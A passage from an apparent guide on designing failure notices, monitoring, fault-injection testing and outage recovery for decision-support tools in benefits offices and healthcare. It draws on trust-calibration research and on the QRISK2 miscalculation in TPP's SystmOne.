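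Requiring reviewers to record their own reasons makes it harder to approve or refuse a case on the score alone. It also leaves a record that the organization can use if the law entitles the person to reasons. If each reviewer in the five-person office spends 45 minutes on a case and the extra writing takes three, the office would handle about 47 cases a day instead of 50, still more than its usual 39 referrals. If reviews were shorter, the same three minutes would reduce capacity by a larger proportion.

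Reviewers can also satisfy the requirement by typing "high score", so the form should ask for a fact from the file, preferably before it shows the score. Even that may not be enough: in *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions encouraged people to think more critically about an AI's suggestions, but users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

A tool-wide banner such as "Explanations unavailable since 10:42" lets reviewers know about the fault before they open an affected case, and saves each of them from reporting it. But it also appears on cases the fault doesn't affect, so it suits a total outage better than a partial one.

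For some tools, though, a banner that everyone sees may be the only safe choice. DWP, for example, does not tell staff whether its model referred a case or the case is a control. A notice about the model on one case would reveal that the model had referred it.

### One fault and two messages

The wording also matters. Suppose the explanation module has stopped responding but the score is sound. A bad message would be:

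> Some AI insights may be limited at this time. Please use caution.

A better one would be:

> Reasons are unavailable because the explanation module has not responded since 10:42. The 30% score is not affected. Before you decide, check the claim form, address history and bank account record.

The first message could describe almost any fault. A reviewer can't tell whether the score is still valid, and "use caution" could mean declining the claim, approving it or working more slowly. The second message identifies the missing part, confirms that the score is sound and tells the reviewer what to do next. The time it gives also helps reviewers recognize a repeat notice about the same outage.

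The tool must generate the sentence about the score from the status flag. If that sentence is fixed text, it will be false the first time the scoring service and the explanation module fail together.

Vague caution can make people less willing to follow any advice, good or bad. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports earlier research in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept AI answers, but no more accurate. If a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases and a warning makes reviewers reject an extra 5% of its recommendations, right and wrong alike, they will reject 4.5 more correct recommendations to avoid 0.5 wrong ones.

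### Whether notices change decisions

People adjust poorly when a tool deteriorates without explanation. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyzed a study in which 100 people each made 30 chess decisions with AI advice. For one group, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th decision. That group had chosen good moves 70% of the time in the ten decisions before the change. This fell to 21% in the next five decisions and recovered to only 33% in the last five.

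The moves participants chose before seeing the advice did not deteriorate in the same way, so the loss came from following the AI. Only about four of the 48 participants with a usable baseline got back to 90% of their earlier performance, though ten decisions may be too few to show how far people would eventually recover. Liu's analysis did not test a failure notice, but it gives an idea of how much a notice would need to improve performance.

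The most encouraging result for notices comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a neural network that helped them detect and handle icing. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

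Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. The comparison resembles the choice between a status flag on each case and a training manual that gives the tool's average accuracy.

A pilot, however, soon feels the effect of a wrong response and can correct it. A benefits reviewer who approves a fraudulent request may never find out, so a notice has to help the reviewer before the decision. The display also reported changes in a working system's confidence. A notice that an explanation is missing is simpler, but it doesn't tell the reviewer whether the score is right.

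An experiment closer to office work had less encouraging results. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people without medical jobs to answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of a language model, which was wrong on four of them. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw it for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. Everyone could follow links or search the web before answering.

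| Uncertainty shown for | Correct answers | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.7% | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| The whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% |
| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Marking individual words increased agreement with the AI, and marking the reasoning steps reduced outside checking. The size of the drop in link clicks is doubtful, because another analysis in the paper gives rates of only 12% and 20% for the same group, but web searches also fell. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people felt able to judge the answer from the display and so saw less need to look elsewhere.

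Partial explanations carry this danger. A list of reasons with one item marked unavailable could look so thorough that the reviewer doesn't open the file. The good message above includes an instruction to check a particular record, which is meant to prevent this, but the experiment did not test such instructions. It tested estimates of uncertainty, which are often overconfident in language models. A timeout flag records a fact, so it should be more dependable.

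Some participants also became suspicious when they found broken links in the AI's answer and concluded that the AI had made a mistake. A visible fault may therefore prompt more checking than a polished estimate of uncertainty, although this is based on individual comments and not a measured effect.

General disclaimers have a similar weakness to hedged wording. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a disclaimer about relying on AI with two other interventions and a control group. Its 400 participants answered logical reasoning questions and made numerical estimates. With the disclaimer, fewer people moved almost all the way to the AI's numerical estimate. Overall, the three interventions reduced overreliance but generally did not make participants better at judging when to rely on the AI.

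Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2022) ask in *Seamful XAI* which flaws a tool should reveal. They call a mismatch between the designers' assumptions and the conditions of use a "seam". In their example, a lending tool rejects a good customer who has four active loans. The law now allows five, but the model still applies the old limit of three. The reasons the tool gives look normal, so the loan officer has no grounds to object. If the screen mentioned the outdated limit, the officer could ask for a manual review.

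The researchers asked 43 people to design such notices for an invented lending tool. Most were AI practitioners and researchers, and five were loan officers. The participants wrote 85 seams and chose to show 47. Each seam shown had to help the loan officer act on the output, contest it or adapt it to another use. Of the 47, 35 concerned what happens after the tool goes into service, such as inconsistent input data and late updates.

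The study by Ehsan and colleagues is the closest of this research in subject to office decisions, but it provides the weakest evidence of an effect. Participants said the approach would help people question the AI, but the study did not measure lending decisions. It also dealt mainly with lasting limitations, which a designer can describe in advance, whereas an outage notice has to appear within seconds and disappear when the fault ends. The rule that each notice must help someone do something applies equally to both.

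None of these studies tested an outage notice on experienced office reviewers. The evidence favors specific, current information over general warnings, but it doesn't show how much a good notice would improve decisions about credit or benefits.

### Why people ignore warnings, and what to do about it

The main objection to these notices is that people stop reading warnings they see constantly. Hospitals provide plenty of evidence of this. Al Wahsh and colleagues counted about 3.7 million interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic in six months. Eleven of about 1,500 alert types accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for the other types.

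The largest source of overrides was a reminder to verify a patient's home medications. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff took no action 99% of the time. But pharmacists and physicians share this task, and the alert also appeared when a physician opened the record before the pharmacist had finished, when the physician could reasonably dismiss it. The figures therefore include both irrelevant alerts and relevant ones that people ignored, with no way to separate them.

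A permanent banner in a decision tool would soon have the same problem. If a fault affects 2% of cases, a reviewer who handles ten cases a day sees an affected one about once a week. The banner is irrelevant to the other 49 cases that week, so it is reasonable for the reviewer to get used to ignoring it.

The first remedy is to warn about the affected case rather than the whole tool. The second is to interrupt the user only when the missing information could change the decision. In the earlier one-input model, each additional claim on the same bank account added 1.2 to the log-odds of fraud. The table extends that model to three claims with different amounts of other evidence and shows the score each would get for every possible result of the failed account check.

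| Other evidence of fraud | Account not shared | Shared with one claim | Shared with two claims | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.4% | 1.3% | 4.3% | Pay; record the failed check in the log |
| Moderate | 5% | 14% | 35% | Refer, with a prominent notice |
| Strong | 38% | 67% | 87% | Refer as usual, with a line in the reasons panel |

The referral limit is 25%, so the failed check can change the route only for the claim with moderate evidence. The claim with strong evidence reaches a reviewer anyway, but that reviewer still needs to know that nobody has checked the account. The calculation requires a working model and a realistic upper limit on the missing value. If the scoring service itself is down, the failure affects every case, so a banner is appropriate.

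Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, propose a different trigger, which is evidence that a person trusts the system too much or too little. They note that many researchers have studied continuous displays of what a system is doing, but few have tried to detect this problem. A decision tool might prompt a reviewer who approves several unexplained cases in a row, each in under a minute. But the cases may simply be easy, and reviewers may dislike being timed.

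Warnings should also disappear when the fault does. The banner can follow the live status of the dependency, but it would flicker if the service repeatedly recovered and failed. Waiting for five minutes of normal operation before removing the banner avoids this. The notice on an individual case should remain until the tool has scored or explained that case again. If the score changes while a reviewer has the case open, the screen should show the old score, the new score and the time of the change. The log should keep the original notice whether or not the score changes.

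Once reviewers learn that the tool flags missing information, they will take the absence of a warning as a sign that everything is present. A fault that the tool does not detect then becomes more misleading than it would be if the tool gave no warnings at all. Training for reviewers should therefore explain which failures the tool can and can't detect.

### What to tell supervisors and the person affected

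Supervisors need the pattern across cases, which a reviewer with ten files can't see. They also need to know what will happen next. Half an hour into an outage of the scoring service, a useful message in the example office would be:

> The scoring service has been down since 10:42. 31 requests are waiting, and 2 of them are urgent. The tool will switch to the fallback at 11:42 unless you stop it.

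The supervisor can then move the urgent cases to a person and decide whether the switch makes sense. One message at the start, one when the tool's mode changes and one on recovery should be enough. A daily count of complete, stale, substituted and missing results would also reveal a slow rise in partial results.

The person affected does not need to know about calibration or model versions. A claimant whose payment is late mainly needs to know that nobody has accused them of anything, when to expect a decision and how to get help sooner:

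> We have not decided your request yet because one of our systems is not working. Nothing in your request caused the delay. We will decide by 4 p.m. tomorrow. If you cannot buy food or pay rent before then, call us and a member of staff will look at your request today.

The organization should send this message only if it has the staff to keep both promises. The message also has to be true, so a claimant whose request was already under a fraud check should not receive it. It does not name the failed system because a fraudster could use that information to choose when to apply.

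If an organization has made a decision while part of the tool was down, it should tell the person affected more than that there was a delay. A borrower refused on a fallback score should be told that the lender used a different method from usual and how to ask a person to review the decision. A missing explanation rarely matters to an approved applicant, and mentioning it could make them doubt a decision that is final.

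## How to test the failure path and repair decisions made during an outage

Screen notices cover only the failures that the tool detects, so a team needs other ways to find the rest. Uptime, the share of the time that a service answers requests, does not show whether the answers are right. Five other measures are more useful:

| Measure | Change to look for | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a full explanation | Fall | The explanation module is failing or lacks some of its data |
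| Share of cases using a substitute | Rise | A dependency is failing and the tool has noticed |
| Distribution of scores | Many identical scores, or a general shift upwards | A default value, or a lost calibration step |
| Flag rate, the share of cases above the threshold | Fall or rise | A low or high default, or a missing input |
| Override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject | Rise or fall | Reviewers are seeing bad advice, or have stopped checking it |

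The first two measures depend on status flags, so they exclude any failure the tool doesn't detect. The other three don't rely on flags, but they also change for ordinary reasons, such as a new policy.

All five are available within days, whereas it can take months to learn whether a decision was right. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems in use at a large healthcare organization. Missing inputs and late data gave early signs of trouble, while checks against patients' outcomes came later because outcomes took time to reach the records.

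Even a weekly count of how often a tool runs can reveal a fault. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 AI tools that process medical scans. A weekly email lists the count for each tool, and for two of them it fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description of a type of scan, so the routing software no longer recognized it. In the other, a change to the technical systems had cut the tool off from its scans. Before the team began monitoring systematically in 2024, it often learned of missing results from radiologists.

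### How long a silence has to last

An alert that rarely fires can be silent for weeks by chance. If it fires λ times a week on average and the firings are independent, the probability of no firings in *t* weeks is e^(−λ*t*). This drops to 5% when λ*t* is about 3, so the alert must be silent for about 3/λ weeks before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

One of the two Mayo tools that stopped had usually run 29 times a week, so about 17 hours of silence would have been enough to suggest a failure, or a little longer because scans cluster in the daytime. Another Mayo tool runs only three times a week and would have to be silent for a week. An alert that fires once a month would have to be silent for three months.

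A 5% limit is too loose for a team that watches many alerts. The Oregon study by Kassakian and colleagues covered 8,300 alert-months (an alert-month is one alert observed for one month). A monthly check with a 5% limit would have raised about 415 false alarms over those alert-months, whereas the study identified 21 suspicious patterns. A limit of one in a thousand would cut the false alarms to about eight, but an alert would have to stay silent for longer, 6.9/λ weeks, before the check flagged it. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes the same trade-off for control charts, which plot a measure over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range.

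Partial failures are harder to detect. In the earlier example, the tool normally flags 7.8% of requests. If a random fifth of the scores fail and the tool treats them as low risk, it flags 6.24%. The standard deviation of the flag rate in *n* requests is √(0.078 × 0.922 / *n*).

- In 10,000 requests, the standard deviation is 0.27 percentage points. The fall of 1.56 points is nearly six times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation.
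- In 500 requests, it is 1.2 points. The fall is only 1.3 times as large, and chance alone would produce one of that size about one time in ten.

The fall reaches three standard deviations after about 2,660 requests. That takes just over five days in an office that receives 500 requests a day, and more than five months in one that receives 500 a month.

More elaborate statistical methods help only to a limited extent. *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) tested six methods, including one for finding when an alert's average rate changed. All six found the known malfunctions in four systems, according to the summary in *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*. But finding a known fault in old data is easier than raising an alarm in time, and no method can extract much information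 from a few hundred cases.

### Test cases with known answers

A small office should therefore send test cases with known answers through the live tool. One could be a copy of the invented request from the first section. The tool should score it 0.30, list the shared bank account as the main reason and send it to a reviewer. A program that submits this case every 15 minutes and checks the result will detect a total failure within 15 minutes, however few real requests the office receives. If a random fifth of requests fail, the program has a better than 95% chance of hitting at least one failure in 14 tests, which take about three and a half hours.

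Test cases reveal only the faults that affect them. A short file will not time out when long ones do, so the set should include a long file, a shared account, a true income of zero and a claimant with no history. Each case should begin as a stored record and follow the same path as a real request, but the tool must stop before it makes a payment. The statistics should exclude test cases, and the team must update the expected answers whenever it changes the model.

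### How the Mayo Clinic looks for malfunctioning alerts

Test cases are impractical for an organization with thousands of rules, each written for a different situation. Al Wahsh and colleagues describe a quicker way to decide which ones to investigate. From January to June 2023, the Mayo Clinic's hospitals generated 51.1 million alert events from about 3,125 types of alert. Roughly 1,500 of those types interrupted the user, and the team worked through them in three stages:

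1. **Screen.** The team listed the interruptive alerts on which staff took no action. It left out warnings about drug interactions and allergies.
2. **Identify.** It ranked the alerts by how often they appeared and graphed each one, looking for points where the frequency at least doubled "in either direction". It also sorted them by hospital, department and type of user. A panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff then reviewed the leading alerts in one session.
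3. **Correct.** It chose which alerts to fix, considered what was technically feasible and recommended a permanent owner for each.

Eleven alerts caused nearly half of all overrides; eight of them were stable and three had risen sharply. The panel did not recognize one of those three, an isolation alert that surged in April 2023, so the team interviewed technical staff and people at the hospital where most of the overrides occurred. The alert had originally served infection control administrators, but a later change had made it interrupt nurses as well. The nurses, many of them new, felt the task was not theirs. The team recommended showing the alert silently, and only to the administrators.

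The graphs showed which alert to investigate, but explaining it required interviews. Al Wahsh and colleagues do not report how the number of overrides changed after the redesign, so the evidence supports the method more for finding problems than for solving them.

A benefits office could adapt the ranking by counting how often each reason appears in its explanations and watching for falls as well as rises. If "shared bank account" normally appears 60 times a week and drops to 10, someone should check the account lookup. That check needs to be assigned to someone. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports from its interviews that most institutions monitored their AI only with ad hoc methods. One informatics chief recalled that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, and that a yearly check was the first improvement.

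### Breaking the explanation module on purpose

Monitoring finds faults after they occur, whereas fault injection means causing a fault deliberately to see whether the tool responds as designed. Before each test, the team should write down the screen, record and decision it expects, because otherwise it may accept any result that looks reasonable. It can run the tests on a separate copy of the tool first, then repeat them on the live tool using only test cases.

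The four tests below use the invented request, with its score of 0.30:

1. **Cut the module off.** Block its network connection.
2. **Delay it.** Make it reply after three seconds when the tool waits only two.
3. **Feed it stale data.** Give it a bank account list that is 30 hours old, when the limit is 24, and that dates from before the account was shared.
4. **Return a well-formed wrong answer.** Swap the two main contributions, so that the new address gets +0.15 and the shared account +0.08.

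| Fault | Expected screen | Expected record | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | "30%" and a notice that the reasons are unavailable | Score complete; explanation missing, no reply | The case still goes to a reviewer, who reads the whole file and writes down the reasons |
| Delay | The same notice after two seconds | Score complete; explanation missing, timed out; late reply logged separately | The same as for the cut |
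| Stale data | "30%" and a notice that the bank account check is out of date | Score complete; explanation stale, data 30 hours old | The case still goes to a reviewer, who looks up the account |
| Wrong answer | A normal screen with the reasons in the wrong order | Explanation marked complete, until a test case exposes the fault | The case still goes to a reviewer, who may ask about the move instead of the account |

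The first test may also show that the tool loses the score along with the reasons, as the code in the first section did, and pays the request automatically.

When testing the delay, the team should also send many requests at once, since a queue of waiting calls can slow down the scoring service too. Cook and colleagues report that their tool for outlining arteries in the neck and brain often ran for over an hour on very large scans before it failed. Specialists typically finished a case in 19 minutes with the tool's output and 44 without it, so waiting for the tool could take longer than doing the work by hand. Each failure looked like a separate problem until the annual review compared failed scans with successful ones. The team then stopped sending the largest scans to the tool.

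The tool can detect the stale list by its age, which exceeds the limit, or by its remaining contributions, which add up to a score of 0.15 instead of 0.30. The team should repeat the test with a correct list that is 23 hours old to make sure the tool accepts it.

The wrong answer passes the addition check, so the team should not expect an error message. If the fault also affects the next test case, that test should raise the alarm within 15 minutes. The tool should then mark every explanation since the last successful test as suspect, so the office can reopen those cases.

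### Drills for reviewers

An office needs drills to find out whether reviewers can work without the tool, because fault injection does not show this. Most published drills come from hospitals.

In July 2024 a South Korean hospital rehearsed the loss of its main record system in a virtual copy of the building. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* that 60 staff took all seven simulated outpatients from registration to payment, in 26 to 47 minutes each, and that the bills matched those from the normal system. The drill also exposed a flaw in the backup prescription program, which did not label orders as laboratory, pharmacy or radiology.

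The result is weak evidence about capacity, because the hospital normally handles about 3,500 outpatient visits a day and the 60 people in the drill had only seven patients. The same staff had also taken part in the previous year's drill.

Hospitals can test the failure path with real patients during planned maintenance. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its system for about 90 minutes from 2 a.m. Staff issued 22 prescriptions through a backup program, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds each to complete. Staff knew about the shutdown in advance and the night was quiet, so a sudden failure at midday would be harder to handle.

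Both exercises removed the system openly. Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, instead gave 20 intensive care nurses false readings. Actors played patients who felt well while their monitors showed dangerously low blood pressure. No nurse rejected the readings while the monitors went wrong one by one. Twelve nurses rejected them after all the monitors were sounding alarms and a colleague had given hints. Of the other eight, four stopped treating the patients because they were unsure what to do, and four continued with treatment that would have harmed a real patient.

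The nurses who rejected the readings talked to the patients more and spent more time at the central monitor, where they could compare all the patients' readings. The study had only 20 participants, so the exact proportion means little, but the result is a good reason to include some false scores in a drill as well as missing ones.

The example office could hold a drill each quarter in which its five reviewers each decide ten old cases with known outcomes. This would use a full day's capacity, and the 39 referrals that normally arrive that day would take about four days to clear. If reviewers usually get 80% right, chance alone can move the result by about 11 percentage points in either direction, so one drill will not detect a modest loss of skill. It can quickly reveal practical problems before an outage does, such as a reviewer who cannot open the address records without the tool. Amazon's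 advice to exercise fallbacks often serves the same purpose.

### Finding and re-deciding the affected cases

After the service returns, how well the office can repair the decisions made during the outage depends on what the tool stored at the time. Suppose the tool handled 10,000 requests, flagged 624 and paid the other 9,376. A month later, the office discovers that 2,000 of the paid requests had been given a low default score. As before, reviewers have time for 11 extra cases a day.

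| Stored with each request | What the office has to do | Working days of review |
|---|---|---|
| Status flag and inputs | Rescore 2,000 requests and review the 156 that the tool now flags | 15 |
| Inputs only | Rescore 9,376 requests and review the same 156 | 15 |
| Status flag only | Review 2,000 requests by hand | 182 |
| Neither | Review 9,376 requests by hand | 853 |

The second row looks as good as the first only because the inputs in this example are correct. If a failed lookup had stored a false zero as the number of shared accounts, rescoring would repeat the mistake. With a status flag on the lookup, the office could identify which inputs to fetch again. Without one, the office also wouldn't rescore anything unless it suspected that something had gone wrong.

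The next step is to rank the cases by likely harm, starting with ongoing harm. After an outage with a high default, honest claimants still waiting for money should come first, followed by those the office wrongly refused who have since found help elsewhere. Possibly fraudulent payments can usually wait, and the office can rank them by amount times probability of fraud.

Re-deciding a case means determining whether the original decision was wrong and, separately, what should happen now. The first question requires the facts, model version and threshold from the original date, while the second requires current facts. A claimant refused an advance in March may have found work by May and no longer need it, but the refusal may have left them in debt.

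The office should then tell people what went wrong, whether the decision has changed and how to challenge it. It should also correct the records it will use to train the next model. If it can't establish whether the fault affected someone, it should tell that person so and offer a new review.

### QRISK2: seven years of wrong scores

A fault in English general practice shows how such a repair works on a large scale. QRISK2 is a calculator that estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Family doctors (GPs) use it when deciding whether to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The software company TPP had built a copy into its record system, SystmOne.

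Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that some medical codes were missing from the tool and others were translated incorrectly into the codes SystmOne used. The scores could be too high or too low. The problem went back to 2009, and TPP identified it in April 2016.

According to an NHS England letter reprinted in Pulse's *In full*, the error arose when the calculator was filled in automatically from the patient's record, or when practices used the scores to search for patients. If a doctor cleared the form and typed in the data, the score was correct. Testing the calculator with typed data would therefore have missed the error, so test cases need to start as stored records.

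After seven years of silent failure, TPP disabled the tool at the direction of the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices. According to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, GPs saw a message saying the tool was "disabled until further notice" and directing them to the online version, which worked correctly. The message made the failure visible and gave GPs a sound fallback.

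Early estimates of the number of affected patients were too low. Practice Index's *Software glitch raises statin doubts* mentions about 50,000, but by 10 June TPP put the number at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices. TPP said most of the errors were too small to change treatment, and MHRA (2016) described the overall risk to the affected patients as low.

TPP recalculated the scores and produced lists for each practice. NHS England's clinical directors suggested reviewing patients in this order:

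| Priority | Current treatment | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statins | Below 20% | 20% or higher, or the patient has a condition that calls for statins anyway |
| 2 | No statins | Below 10% | 10% to 20% |
| 3 | Statins | 10% or higher | Below 10% |
| 4 | High blood pressure without medication for it | Below 20% | 20% or higher |

Patients who might need statins but were not taking them took priority over patients who might be taking them unnecessarily. The letter told practices to inform every patient whose score had been wrong by a clinically significant amount, and to explain how the error had happened and what the patient could do. A national health data body traced patients who had moved to practices with other software, and it passed on their old and new scores.

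Reviewing the patients took much longer than fixing the software. TPP corrected the calculator in June 2016, but NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) shows that the scheme to pay practices for the reviews did not start until 28 February 2017. TPP funded a payment of £6.50 per affected patient, or about £650 for a typical practice. Practices had until 31 October 2017 to start any treatment that patients needed. They also had to declare how many records they had reviewed and how many patients needed a consultation. Some practices had probably reviewed many of their patients before the scheme started, since they had received the lists in June 2016.

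The repair was possible because the records still contained the old scores. But TPP calculated the new scores from each patient's latest data, so a difference between the two could come from the coding error, several years of ageing, or a new illness or treatment. If the records had also included each score's inputs and the codes the calculator had read, TPP could have recalculated the score for the original date and isolated the effect of the error.

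The correct score from the time would not have been enough to tell whether a past decision was wrong, because the threshold for offering statins fell from 20% to 10% in 2014. If a patient's true score was 15% but the tool displayed 8%, the error would have made no difference in 2012, but in 2015 it would have kept the patient from being offered statins.

Recalculating the score could not show whether patients in the third group needed statins. They had started statins after a score above 10%, and their new score was below 10%. Statins lower cholesterol, which is one of the inputs, so the low score could mean that they had never needed the drug or that the drug was working. NHS England advised doctors to tell these patients that nobody knew what their correct untreated score would be, and to let them choose between staying on statins and stopping for a trial period. A saved copy of the inputs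 from before treatment would have made it possible to calculate the correct score for that date, but not the untreated score for 2016.
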